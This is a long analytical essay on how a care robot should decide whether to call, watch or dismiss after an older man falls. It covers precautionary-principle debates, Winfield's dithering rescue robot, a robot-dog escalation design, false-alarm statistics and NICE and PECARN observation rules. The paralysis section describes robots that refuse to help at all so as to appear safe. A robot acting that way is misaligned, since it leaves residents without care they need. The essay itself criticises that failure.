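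A minimum standard of plausibility helps more. The robot would consider a feared harm only if there is a credible explanation of how it could happen and some sign that it might have happened. A bleed inside the man's skull meets this standard because he is 78, he fell, and his head was near the frame. So does a shortage of ambulances on a night when the service has announced one. The possibility that the nurse might trip on her way to him does not. The robot would also drop the last column of the maximin table, unless it had reason to think that another resident needed the nurse at that moment.

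The philosopher David Resnik, whose version of the principle uses this test, says a threat can be plausible without being probable. That may be right in environmental policy, but a robot has to apply the test thousands of times, and its designers will have to decide how strong a sign is enough. That is hard to do without a rough sense of how often such signs precede an injury. The test therefore still seems to depend on a coarse judgement of probability. This isn't a reason to reject it, since a coarse judgement may be all the evidence supports.

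Daniel Steel addresses the conflict between dangers more directly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his account, a usable precautionary rule names a harm, a level of knowledge about it and a precaution to take. The precaution must be proportional, which requires consistency and efficiency. It is consistent if the same rule does not also recommend against it, and efficient if it is the least burdensome of the consistent precautions. To find the right rule, the designer fixes a safety target and then looks for the least demanding level of knowledge that still gives consistent advice.

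Suppose the care home's target is that no resident should die of an unchecked injury. Its first rule might be "if a death is conceivable, send an ambulance". This rule is inconsistent, because sending the ambulance could conceivably cause a death elsewhere, so the rule also counts against sending it. A rule that required a scan to confirm a bleed before anyone acted would be consistent, but it would break another of Steel's requirements, that uncertainty must not become a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. A rule between these two might be "if an older person has fallen and nobody can rule out a blow to the head, have a human check them". That rule doesn't normally recommend against the nurse's visit it calls for. If a video call with the nurse would work as well as a visit, efficiency favours the call.

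This is a good answer to the charge that precaution must paralyse, but it doesn't cover every case. If one resident may have hit his head while another is struggling to breathe, and there is only one nurse, the rule recommends sending her to both. She can't go to both at once, so somebody has to compare how likely and how serious each case is.

### Peterson's formal argument

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) proves two theorems and argues they show that no version of the principle can be a reasonable decision rule when an outcome may be fatal.

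Under the first version of the principle he tests, an act is better than another if it is less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, and two acts are equally good if they are equally likely to lead to one. Suppose there are two ways of getting the man back into his chair, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fall. The first leaves him bruised 70% of the time and the second 30%. The rule counts them as equally good because the chance of death is the same. But the second is surely better, because it is less likely to bruise him and everything else is equal. These two judgments contradict each other. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that the conflict remains even if people can't compare every likelihood or every pair of outcomes, so this common way of avoiding it fails.

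A defender can simply drop the second part of the rule and let bruises break the tie, and Stewart allows that some would. Peterson's other theorem is aimed at a more careful version. As Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets it out, the rule now applies only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, their chances are not negligible, and one act is sufficiently more likely than the other to lead to one. Peterson shows that this rule contradicts three other conditions taken together:

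- An act that turns out at least as well as another, whatever the circumstances, is not worse than it.
- Preferences put all acts in a consistent order.
- If a good non-fatal outcome becomes less likely compared with a better or worse one in a way that makes the act worse, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

An extra chance of a bruise can be worth accepting to reduce the chance of death, and at some exchange rate the two balance. At that rate the two acts are equally good, yet under the precautionary rule the one with the lower chance of death must be better.

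Boyer-Kassem replies that this assumes enough ordinary benefits can make up for a fatal outcome. Defenders of precaution deny that, because they consider a fatal outcome different in kind. He adds that Peterson's framework requires a known list of outcomes, while many writers think the precautionary principle matters most when the list is incomplete. He also thinks Peterson's formal rule misstates the principle. Peterson answered these objections, but Boyer-Kassem stood by them.

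The reply may succeed for an extinction or a nuclear accident, but I doubt it suits a care robot.

Helping a man of 78 to stand always carries some chance of a fatal fall, and he accepts that risk to get to breakfast. A robot that refused every such risk would leave him in bed. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) gives proofs that precaution is hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. A care robot should probably give avoiding grave harm heavy weight rather than absolute priority.

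Peterson leaves the precautionary principle other roles, such as guiding what people assume when evidence is limited. Toxicologists make this kind of assumption when they divide a dose that seems acceptable in animals, usually by 100, to set one for humans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that such a default is not a judgement about the substance's actual properties. Similarly, a robot can act as if the man is injured while still recording a 5% probability that he is. If it recorded him as injured, its makers would later be fitting their model to a cautious assumption rather than to the robot's estimate.

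### The robot that dithered

A robot can also freeze when its rule permits a good action. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot called A a rule for rescuing people. If the human would be equally safe whatever A did, A protected itself. Otherwise it chose the action least dangerous for the human, even at some risk to itself. In their example, a safe outcome has a danger score of 0, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall into a hole 10, so A should bump into someone to keep them out of the hole.

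The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. Other robots stood in for the humans. They couldn't detect the hole, but they swerved to avoid obstacles, so A could save one by getting in its way. Every half-second, A's software simulated about 30 possible actions, each 10 seconds ahead, and chose again from scratch.

| Trial | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A alone | A avoided the hole every time |
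| 2 | One robot heading for the hole | A saved it every time |
| 3 | Two robots heading for the hole, 33 runs | A saved one in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14 |

The paper reports that A rescued at least one robot in about 58% of runs in the third trial, and two in 9%. Winfield (2014) gives the counts in a blog post with the same title, *Towards an Ethical Robot*. He writes that in the runs where A saved neither robot, it clearly had time to save one. It set off towards one, detected the danger to the other, turned, and no longer had time to save either.

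The 14 failures don't show how often a rescue robot would fail in practice, because the researchers deliberately balanced the two dangers. They also left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose it. That is a respectable reason, but leaving the rule out was also a decision, and in 14 runs it probably left both robots worse off than a coin toss would have. A succeeded largely because small random differences in starting position and timing sometimes put one robot in danger first.

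An expected-harm robot could dither in this way too, if it recalculated twice a second, had two nearly equal scores and kept no memory of what it had started. A also had an advantage that a care robot lacks, because a tracking system supplied everyone's position and the danger was visible. When an injury is hidden, the robot's estimate may change from one reading to the next. If the man's estimated chance of injury keeps crossing the 2% threshold, the robot could start a call, cancel it and start again.

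Later work has not really settled the matter. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the decision software in a simulated five-by-five grid so that a program could check every possible run. They proved that if the robot believed a person was in danger and believed it had a safe path to them, that person never fell in. They couldn't prove that nobody ever fell, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person. Whenever both people moved towards the hole at once, the hole happened to block the robot's path to one of them, so the proof doesn't cover the situation that caused the dithering, in which the robot had to choose between two people it could reach.

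Winfield has also shared a clip from newer experiments, programmed by Dieter Vanderelst, in which an "indecisive robot" saves both, but one clip can't show how often that happens. Evidence of this kind was scarce. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had put even limited moral principles into real robots.

### Three kinds of paralysis

People use "paralysis" for several failures that need different repairs.

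| Kind | What the robot does | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permitted action | Stands beside the man without calling, watching or helping | A rule strikes out every option that could end badly | Rank the bad options instead of deleting them |
| Endless switching | Starts a call, cancels it and starts again | It decides afresh each moment between nearly equal options | Make it finish what it starts unless another option is clearly better |
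| Refusal of care | Stops helping him to stand at all | Its designers count the harm it does but not the harm of leaving him alone | Count both |

Stewart notes that some decision theorists avoid ruling out every option by stipulating that the status quo is always allowed. This is risky when a robot is with someone who may be injured, because a bleed can worsen while the robot stands still. A better fallback is to contact a human and limit how long the robot waits for an answer.

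Switching back and forth between calling and cancelling is the easiest problem to fix. The robot could call the nurse when its estimate of the chance of injury rises above 2% and consider cancelling only if it falls below 1%. Letting only the nurse cancel would be even simpler. If two residents fall at once and the robot can't tell who is worse off, it should pick one at random, go to them, and tell the nurse about the other.

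Refusal of care is the hardest to notice, because the robot looks safe. In the earlier example, ten residents were injured in 10,000 assists. A robot that declined to help anyone would record no injuries. But if the residents then stood up by themselves and were hurt in 3 of every 1,000 attempts, there would be 30 injuries, perhaps in rooms where no robot was watching.

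## Calling for help by default, and the cost of false alarms

A robot that contacts a human by default, and waits only a fixed time for an answer, should avoid most kinds of paralysis, because it always has a permitted action and can't put off the call indefinitely. Stop-and-escalate is one such default. Meng and colleagues built a version of it for the Unitree Go1, a commercial robot dog.

### How the robot dog decides to call

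Software on a laptop looks for four signs of trouble in video and speech.

| Sign | What counts | Weight | How long it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | The body's centre drops by over 30% of the picture's height within 1.2 seconds | 0.55 | 30 seconds |
| Distress | A set phrase, such as "I feel dizzy" | 0.50 | 10 seconds |
| Lying down | At least 5 seconds | 0.35 | While it lasts |
| Closed eyes | At least 5 seconds | 0.25 | While it lasts |

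The software adds the weights of the active signs and caps the total at 1. A total of 0.50 or more starts a safety check, in which the robot stops moving, raises its body slightly, switches a light to yellow and asks, "Are you okay?" Either lying down or closed eyes alone also starts a check, although each has a weight below 0.50.

The person has 60 seconds to answer if the total is below 0.70, 40 seconds if it is at least 0.70 but below 0.90, and 20 seconds if it is 0.90 or higher. If the person says "help", the robot declares an emergency at once. If the person doesn't say "okay" in time, the robot sounds an alarm and sends alerts over the home network, and also by email or text message if someone has set that up.

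New signs can bring the deadline forward, but nothing can push it back:

new deadline = the earlier of (current deadline) and (now + wait for the current total)

If a man falls, the robot's deadline for raising the alarm is 60 seconds later. If the software registers seven seconds after the fall that he is lying down, the total rises to 0.90 and the deadline moves to 27 seconds after the fall. Even if he then gets up without speaking, the robot raises the alarm at 27 seconds. This prevents the endless switching described earlier, because a wavering estimate can't cancel a countdown.

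### What the trials tested

Meng and colleagues ran 105 automated trials, feeding invented signs straight into the software. The software passed them all, and its timers were accurate to about a thousandth of a second. In 25 staged trials, one researcher acted out five scenarios five times each, about 1.2 metres from a fixed camera. The alarm came after 60 seconds when there was a single sign, after about 46 when the researcher fell and then closed their eyes, and after about 27 when they fell and stayed down.

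These results confirm that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are good. Nobody tested everyday activities that should not raise an alarm, such as sitting down, dozing in a chair or lying on a sofa. A sleeping person may not hear the question, and the robot would then declare an emergency after a minute. The timings also start when the software receives the first sign, so they leave out any delay in noticing the fall.

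Meng and colleagues chose the weights by hand and state that the total is not a calibrated probability, so it cannot be compared with a 2% threshold for calling for help.

### Why one "okay" should not end the case

An "okay" ends the safety check and removes the fall and any distress phrase from the running total. If the man by the bed said "okay" and then, an hour later, "I feel dizzy", the total would be 0.50, rather than 1 with the fall still counted. The waiting time would differ by only 40 seconds, but the alert might also mention the dizziness without the fall, and a nurse would want to know about both. The fall would be missing from the total even if he had said nothing, because a fall stops counting after 30 seconds.

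Answering from the floor is more dangerous. After someone says "okay", the software ignores that they are lying down until they get up, so that a long rest does not set off repeated checks. Under these rules, a man who said "okay" from the floor and then passed out with his face turned away from the camera would not trigger another check.

The prototype requires two reset commands within ten seconds to end an emergency, so that one slip can't cancel the response. But someone in a lucid interval would probably answer during the safety check, which a single word can end. A safer design would let "okay" stop the siren but still record the fall and quietly notify a nurse.

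Waiting for an answer filters out most false alarms. Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*, gave 26 people smartwatches that sounded or vibrated at random times of day, and asked them to cancel each alarm as fast as they could. Within 10 seconds, the 25 people they analysed would cancel 98.3% of alarms that vibrated and 89.4% of those that only beeped. Within 20 seconds, they would cancel 99.6% and 95.5%. The researchers estimate that a 20-second wait would cut one published detector's false alarms from 511 per wearer a year to about 2. Real users would probably be slower, because the participants knew that alarms were coming, the fastest earned a bonus, and nobody was tested at night.

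Cancelling works so well for the watches because they are meant to detect cardiac arrest, and a person whose heart has stopped can't tap a screen. The same wait would remove many true alarms about hidden injuries along with the false ones, because a person with a slow bleed can still cancel.

The harm from waiting also depends on what is wrong with the person. Hup and colleagues cite a 6% fall in the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest for each minute of delay, so a 10-second wait lowers it by about 1%. A minute matters much less for a bleed that develops over hours, but a robot facing a silent man can't tell which he has.

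### The case for a fixed default

A fixed rule of calling for help by default is easy to check. An inspector can stage a fall, stay silent and time the call without knowing how the maker estimated any probability. The robot doesn't have to estimate whether the person's chance of injury is 2% or 10%. It also calls when the person does nothing, which matters because many of the people over 90 whom Fleming and Brayne followed lay on the floor without using their alarms.

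Defenders of fixed defaults add that a company has no call threshold to raise when false alarms become expensive. This is only partly true of the robot dog, because a company can still tune a default unless the definitions behind it are also fixed. If the dog's makers lowered the weight for a fall from 0.55 to 0.49, a fall alone would no longer start a safety check, and few people outside the company would notice.

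The main objection to calling for help by default is that the robot responds the same way to a gentle slide and a hard blow, and treats silence as an emergency although most silent people may be asleep. An expected-harm rule can distinguish these cases if its estimates are accurate enough. The two rules can be compatible, since a designer could calculate in advance that nearly all falls by older residents exceed the threshold for calling, and then program the robot to call after every one. Whether that is sensible depends on how many calls are false alarms and how much harm those false alarms do.

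### How many automatic calls are false

Cars, phones and home alarms already call for help by default, and most of their calls are false alarms. The largest count comes from eCall, which contacts the emergency services after a crash or when someone presses a button. The European Union has required it in new types of car since 2018. *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025), by the European Emergency Number Association, reports that call centres in 15 countries received 356,746 eCalls in 2024, of which 53,682 were real emergencies.

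Alarms in people's homes are closer to those a care robot would raise. In *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service* (2025), a study of people aged 75 or over, 147 participants set off 1,897 alarms. Only 22 were real emergencies, and 14 of those led to a hospital stay. Janovský, Maška and Hána (2024), in *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses*, counted 4,409 alarms from 216 Czech users with an average age of 84. Of those alarms, 732 needed action and 2,438 were accidental.

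Robotaxi companies face this problem when passengers fall asleep. The Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports that remote staff try to wake the rider through the car's speakers, look through its cameras, and call 911 if they can't wake the rider. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% of them led to a hospital trip. San Francisco had 250 in 2025, according to officials in Austin.

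| Source of the calls | Calls | Share that were real | False calls per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in 15 European countries, 2024 | 356,746 | 15% | 6 |
| Personal alarms, Czech Republic, 2019–2021 | 4,409 | 17% | 5 |
| Sleeping robotaxi riders, Austin | 99 | 3% | 32 |
| Home alarms for people aged 75 or over | 1,897 | 1% | 85 |

With a call threshold of 2%, the care robot's designers would accept up to 49 false alarms for each injury found. Only the home alarms exceed that ratio, and many of those false alarms probably did less harm than a needless nurse's visit, because a phone call could resolve them. But "real" means something different in each row. For the robotaxis, it means that an ambulance took the rider to hospital, and for the Czech alarms, it means that the monitoring centre had to act.

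Reed (2025), in *Spoiler Alert*, counts an eCall in Britain as a false alarm if the operator did not connect it to an emergency service. A driver who told the operator he was fine but collapsed that evening from a hidden injury would therefore count as a false alarm. By this measure, about three-quarters of the calls people made by pressing the button in 2024 were false, compared with a third of those the car made automatically. The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) attributes some of the mistaken presses to poor interface design. The automatic calls were probably more reliable because they are triggered only by something like an airbag deployment. A care robot that called for help after every stumble would not have that advantage.

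### What a false alarm costs

Around 80% of eCalls in Finland are false alarms, according to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency. A study it commissioned estimated that eCall prevented one road death between 2019 and 2023, though only about one in eight cars and vans has the system. iPhone in Canada's *iPhone 14 Crash Detection Also Triggering False Emergency Calls in Canada* describes a single false alarm in 2022 that led to a helicopter search costing about $10,000, which found the snowmobiler unharmed.

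False alarms may also worry the people they are meant to protect. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* linked mistaken warnings of an irregular heartbeat to lower confidence in managing chronic symptoms and a poorer sense of physical health, but only ten people in the study had received such warnings.

Dispatchers in Austin treat a sleeping rider as a possible heart attack case if the remote assistant can't tell whether the rider is breathing. The care robot's invented weights suggest why this response is unsuitable for most sleepers. The earlier figures add up to 6 units of harm from sending an ambulance to an uninjured person, and 69 units of harm averted if the person is injured. Sending an ambulance is therefore better than doing nothing only if the chance of injury is above 6/75, or 8%. A 3% chance is enough to justify sending somebody, but not an ambulance.

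A robotaxi company has no nurse to send, but most of these cases would need someone nearby to open the door and shake the rider awake, as taxi drivers do now. The weights may be wrong for riders, though, because an unresponsive person could be dying of something that a crew can reverse within minutes, which would make B much larger.

### When people stop responding

False alarms do further harm if they make people respond less well to true ones. This is often called the "cry wolf" effect or, in hospitals, **alarm fatigue**. Meng and colleagues cite a 2020 review of research on intensive-care nurses for the claim that false alarms make people trust a system less and pay less attention to later alarms. The size of the effect on carers of older people is unclear. *PATROL* notes that some monitoring systems produce as many as five false alarms an hour, but that their evaluations did not explicitly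 measure how long carers took to respond.

A rural fire department in Manitoba, Canada, has already changed its response to automatic crash alerts from iPhones. HeadTopics' *iPhone crash detection feature causes false alarm surge* reports that the department received four of these alerts in 2024, eight in 2025 and 12 so far in 2026. Only four of the 12 were genuine. Drivers often leave a phone on the roof of the car, and it calls for help when it hits the road. The phone counts down before calling, for 10 seconds according to HeadTopics and about 40 according to Mondo's *Vatrogasci izlaze na teren, a tamo ih čeka samo iPhone*, but an owner who has driven away can't cancel the call, however long the countdown is.

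The department no longer sends a full team to these alerts. That seems reasonable when two-thirds are false, but one recent alert came from a burning crash between two lorries and got the crew moving before anyone had phoned 911. Salaz reports in *Rist Canyon Volunteer Fire Department Warns of False Automated 911 Alerts* that Rist Canyon's volunteer firefighters in Colorado get about five false alarms for every real emergency and still respond to every page. False alarms therefore don't have to reduce the response, at least among volunteers who have decided in advance to keep responding.

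Other call centres guard against false alarms by responding only to crashes that someone has confirmed. EENA objects that this defeats the purpose of eCall, which is to get help to people who can't speak. Users can also turn the calls off. Macworld's *How to stop Apple Watch accidentally calling 911/999* reports that organisers of a 2023 festival asked people to disable crash detection because their dancing kept setting it off, and that calls fell by 40% to 60%.

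The effect on the care robot's threshold is easy to calculate. If false alarms halve the chance that a call leads to useful help, B falls from 49 to 24.5, and the threshold rises from 2% to

1 / (1 + 24.5) = 3.9%

The higher of the two earlier estimates puts the man's chance of injury after his denial at 3.7%. If that is right, the robot should call a nurse for him when staff still respond quickly to calls, but not when earlier false alarms, perhaps about other residents, have worn them out.

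This assumes that a false alarm does as much harm as before, which is plausible if the nurse still comes but arrives late or only glances in. If staff ignored half of all calls at random, they would also make half as many needless visits. C and B would both halve, so the threshold would stay at 2%, although the robot would be half as useful.

A designer can include this damage in C from the start. If a robot makes 1,000 calls a year, 50 of them for real injuries, halving B adds 50 × 24.5 = 1,225 units of harm. That is about 1.3 units for each of the 950 false alarms, more than the harm of the needless visit itself. Including it raises C from 1 to 2.3 and the threshold from 2% to about 4.5%.

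A fixed default can't adjust in this way, so the robot goes on calling after every fall, and tired staff choose which calls to answer, usually knowing less about the fall than the robot does. The robot's makers can reduce the damage by making false alarms less disruptive. A message such as "slipped while standing, may have hit his head, says he is fine" lets a nurse finish what she is doing first, whereas with a siren she would come running and find the man on his feet.

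### Who should get the call

Who receives the call affects both B and C. At many alarm services, an operator with no medical training answers first. The Italian service in *Factors Associated with Falls in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* employs trained lay staff and charges €25 a month, plus €50 to €100 for installation and a €100 deposit. In the Swedish town described in *A matter of participation*, an operator passes the alarm to municipal carers, or calls an ambulance if the person asks for one.

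*Informal Caregivers' Perceptions of Self-Efficacy and Subjective Well-Being When Using Telecare* describes two other arrangements. One sends a phone notification only to a relative. The other connects the person to medical staff at a 24-hour call centre, who contact the relative or send help if they get no answer.

The delays and most of the costs in the table are inferences, because they vary so much from place to place.

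| Recipient | Delay | Cost | What they could learn about a hidden injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Seconds to minutes, if someone is free | Low for each call | How he talks and moves, through the robot's own camera and microphone |
| Family | Minutes to hours, depending on who sees the message | No fee, but it worries and disturbs relatives | Whether he seems unlike himself |
| Nurse line | Minutes | Moderate, plus any needless ambulance | Symptoms, medicines and confusion, but nothing that requires touch |
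| Ambulance | Usually the longest wait for a first conversation | High, and the crew is unavailable to others | Pulse, blood pressure, tenderness and alertness, with a scan available at hospital |

None of these people can see a bleed inside the skull, and only an ambulance would take the man straight to a scanner. The bed frame that blocked the robot's view of his head also blocks a remote operator's. The operator can still notice slurred or muddled speech, and can call an ambulance without waiting for proof, as Waymo's agent did in Santa Monica.

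Calling a nurse line is a compromise that could still send ambulances to many uninjured people, because medical judgement by phone can be extremely cautious. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* examined decisions to send an ambulance to people with suspected COVID-19, and found a sensitivity of 95% for death or the need for organ support and a specificity of 17.2%. If a nurse line performed the same way on 1,000 falls like the man's, it would send ambulances to 47 or 48 of the 50 injured people and to about 787 of the 950 uninjured ones. Injuries may be easier or harder to judge by phone than an infection, so these numbers only illustrate the risk.

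There is little evidence that any of these services improves people's health. *Telecare Service Use in Northern Ireland* cites a review that found too little rigorous research on fall detectors and community alarms to judge their effects. It also mentions an English study in which a quick response from a telecare call centre reduced ambulance requests after falls.

In a care home, the robot should call the nurse on duty first, because she can reach the man quickly, examine him and send for an ambulance if she is worried. If he lives alone, medical staff at a call centre are probably the best first contact, with a relative or neighbour to visit him. The robot should call an ambulance directly if he becomes drowsy or confused, can't be woken, or gets sharply worse. Notifying one relative is not enough on its own, because that person may be asleep or on a plane.

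### When the alarm never gets through

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) imagine a neighbour who finds a grandmother collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders aimlessly. The robot was supposed to call for help but didn't. They use the story to argue that robot accidents need to be investigated as rigorously as aircraft accidents, since otherwise the family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what had failed.

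A robot's call for help can also fail to get through. Meng and colleagues did not measure whether their alerts arrived. Their software tries each channel separately and logs any failure. The log would help an investigator later, but it would not get help to someone who lives alone. Apple says that an Apple Watch needs a mobile signal or Wi-Fi calling to phone for help after a crash. Older eCall systems in vehicles depend on 2G and 3G phone networks that operators are closing. Reed estimates that Britain gained more than four million cars and vans with eCall between 2018 and 2020, and many of them could lose the ability to call.

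Backup systems can fail together. In Manitoba, a construction crew cut a fibre cable, and most of the province outside Winnipeg lost its 911 service for about two hours. The phone company's backups also had problems, according to Global News' *Manitoba mayors say 911 outage shows need for contingency plan*, though police knew of no emergency that had been affected. Two channels that each fail 5% of the time will both fail only 0.25% of the time if their failures are independent, but that could rise to nearly 5% if they run through the same cable.

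A single event can also create extra calls and make them harder to answer. A power cut in San Francisco stranded more than a thousand Waymo cars, and reports about them tied up emergency lines, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. In a separate San Francisco incident, someone handling an emergency waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline before reaching a representative. A robot that counted a ringing phone as a completed call would have waited beside a possibly injured person for all 53 minutes without seeking other help.

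The robot should therefore treat a call as made only when a human has acknowledged it. If nobody acknowledges it within a set time, the robot should try the next person on its list, preferably over a different network. Regular test calls would reveal a dead connection before anyone fell. Of the 4,409 Czech alarms, 508 were tests of this kind. If every attempt fails, the robot should tell the man that it has reached nobody. Otherwise he may wait for help that isn't coming when he could still phone a neighbour.

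## Watching and reassessing instead of calling at once

A robot that can reliably reach a nurse doesn't have to call her straight away. It can stay with the man for a fixed observation period, check him at set times, and call if he shows signs of getting worse. These signs are named in advance.

Waiting allows time for symptoms of a hidden injury to appear. A bleed that causes no symptoms in the first minute may cause a headache an hour later, while someone who was only shaken will probably feel better by then. But if the person is injured, waiting delays treatment. The person also has to put up with the checks, and symptoms may not appear until after the robot stops watching.

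### When watching does the least harm

Watching is a kind of test, so, as in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, it suits a middle range of probabilities, where an injury is too likely to dismiss but not likely enough to justify calling at once. But watching is slow, and any injury can worsen in the meantime.

The weights are the same as before: a needless visit does 1 unit of harm, and a prompt call averts 49 units if he is injured. Suppose also that watching costs 0.1 units, catches 80% of injuries, loses 10 of the 49 units through delay in those it catches, and wrongly triggers a call for 5% of uninjured people. An injured man then loses 49 units if the watch misses his injury and 10 if it catches it, an average of 0.2 × 49 + 0.8 × 10 = 17.8. With p as the chance of injury, the expected harms are:

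dismiss: 49p

watch: 0.1 + 17.8p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

call: 1 − p

Dismissing and watching do equal harm at 0.15/31.25, or about 0.5%. Watching and calling do equal harm at 0.85/18.75, or about 4.5%.

| Chance of injury | Dismiss | Watch | Call | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | 3.72 | 1.50 | 0.92 | Call |
| 5% | 2.45 | 1.04 | 0.95 | Call |
| 3.7% | 1.81 | 0.81 | 0.96 | Watch |
| 1.6% | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.98 | Watch |
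| 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Dismiss |

When the robot could only call or stay silent, its decision after the person said "I'm fine" depended on how often injured people deny being hurt. Now that it can also watch, it should do so whether that answer leaves the person's chance of injury at 1.6% or 3.7%.

However, with the other figures unchanged, watching is never the best option, whatever the probability of injury, unless it catches more than about 19% of injuries.

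The calculation ignores that the robot can also adjust how easily a sign triggers a call. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that treating a test's sensitivity and specificity as fixed leads doctors to test too little, because the best setting changes with the starting probability. If a more sensitive trigger catches 90% of injuries but wrongly calls for 15% of uninjured people, the range of injury probabilities in which the robot should watch first extends up to about 5.1%, just far enough to include the man before he has said anything.

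### Why a fast bleed leaves no room to watch

If delay loses 40 units instead of 10, watching is better than dismissing only when the probability of injury is above about 2.07%, and better than calling only when it is below about 1.99%. No probability meets both conditions, so watching is never the best option with these numbers.

A fast bleed inside the skull can behave like this. By the time a pupil widens, the pressure is already dangerous, so a robot that waits for that sign calls when much of the harm is done or about to be. Some treatments also have a deadline. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England's health service, asks clinicians to consider giving tranexamic acid, a drug that slows the breakdown of clots, within two hours of a head injury if the person scores 12 or less on the Glasgow Coma Scale. If a man deteriorates only after the robot has watched him for two hours,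 it is too late to give him the drug within that limit.

The robot can't tell a fast bleed from a slow one at the start, so it has to use the average loss from delay. Suppose delay causes a loss of 40 units for fast injuries and 10 for slow ones, and watching detects both equally often. If the chance of injury is 3.7%, calling at once is better than watching when more than about 18% of the possible injuries are fast.

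NICE tells telephone advice services to send an ambulance if someone with a head injury is not fully conscious, has had a seizure, has a focal deficit such as weakness or trouble speaking, or may have a complex skull fracture. A robot that notices any of these signs should call at once rather than watch and reassess.

### The hospital schedule

NICE's guideline on head injuries (NICE, 2023) sets a minimum frequency of checks for patients admitted to hospital for observation. The timetable below applies to patients who score 15, the highest score on the coma scale.

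| Time after the first assessment | Interval | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 hours | 30 minutes | 4 |
| Next 4 hours | 1 hour | 4 |
| Rest of the first 24 hours | 2 hours | 9 |

If a patient's coma score is below 15, staff check the patient every half-hour until it reaches 15. If a patient who scored 15 deteriorates after the first two hours, staff return to half-hourly checks and restart the timetable. At each check they record the coma score, pupils, limb movements, breathing, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen.

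Any of these signs calls for an urgent reassessment, which a supervising doctor should carry out:

- agitation or abnormal behaviour
- a one-point drop in the coma score that lasts at least 30 minutes
- a drop of three points or more in the eye-opening or verbal part of the score, or two or more in the movement part
- a severe or worsening headache, or persistent vomiting
- new neurological signs, such as unequal pupils or a face or limb that moves less on one side

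NICE filters out some false alarms by requiring a small drop to persist. It also requires a second trained member of staff to confirm a deterioration before anyone contacts the doctor. If nobody is free, staff contact the doctor anyway, so a staff shortage doesn't delay the call.

One NHS hospital's *Head injury policy* applies the same intervals to people who hurt their heads on its premises. A care home could copy them, but under the guideline the robot could not use them in place of a referral if the man had definitely hit his head. NICE advises community services to send anyone with a head injury to an emergency department if they take an anticoagulant, or an antiplatelet drug other than aspirin alone. So if he tells the robot that he banged his head, it should stop watching and call. The earlier illustrative estimate of 7% for a man whose head struck the frame is also above the watching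 band.

### Evidence from children's head injuries

Children provide the best evidence on watching, because doctors have more reason to avoid scanning them. The Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN), a group of US emergency departments, developed a rule with the same three choices as the robot's. *Children With Minor Blunt Head Trauma Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Nigrovic and Kuppermann, 2019) reports that researchers derived the rule from 33,785 children at 25 departments who scored 14 or 15 on the coma scale. The researchers looked for injuries that led to death, neurosurgery, at least 24 hours on a breathing tube, or at least two nights in hospital with the injury visible on a scan.

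The table gives the version for children aged 2 or over. The percentages cover the whole study, including younger children, whose list is slightly different.

| Findings | Risk group | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Altered mental state, or signs of a fracture at the base of the skull | High (14% of children) | Seriously consider a scan |
| Loss of consciousness, vomiting, severe headache, or a violent cause such as a fall from over 5 feet | Intermediate (31%) | Watch, in most cases |
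| None of these | Very low (55%) | No scan |

A later study, *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children* (Holmes, Yen and colleagues, 2024), tested the rule on 19,999 children with minor head injuries at six departments. The rule flagged 210 of the 212 important brain injuries. It cleared 8,957 children, and the two it wrongly cleared did not need neurosurgery. Among 7,542 children with blows to the abdomen, a separate PECARN rule flagged all 145 whose internal injuries needed treatment. That is encouraging for injuries such as a bleeding spleen, but clinicians had examined every child.

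The evidence that watching reduces scans is weaker than it first looks. In an analysis of the original PECARN children, doctors watched 14% before deciding whether to scan. Nigrovic and Kuppermann report that watching nearly halved the odds of a scan after adjustment for severity. But *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* reports a relative fall of only 11% from a rate of 35%, or about four children in every hundred. The adjustment probably matters so much because doctors tended to watch children who seemed worse.

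*The Effect of Patient Observation on Cranial Computed Tomography Rates in Children* (Singh, Hearps and colleagues, 2020) found a much larger effect. Among 18,471 children in Australia and New Zealand, planned watching cut the odds of a scan by about 80%. But the comparison group included every child whose doctor had ordered a scan immediately, so a large difference was almost inevitable. More usefully, watching made no clear difference to scans among very-low-risk children, which supports dismissing a case when the risk is low enough.

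AuntMinnie's *Longer observation cuts pediatric head CT* reports a smaller American study in which each hour of observation was associated with about 70% fewer scans. Part of this association may arise because a child who gets worse is scanned and then no longer observed.

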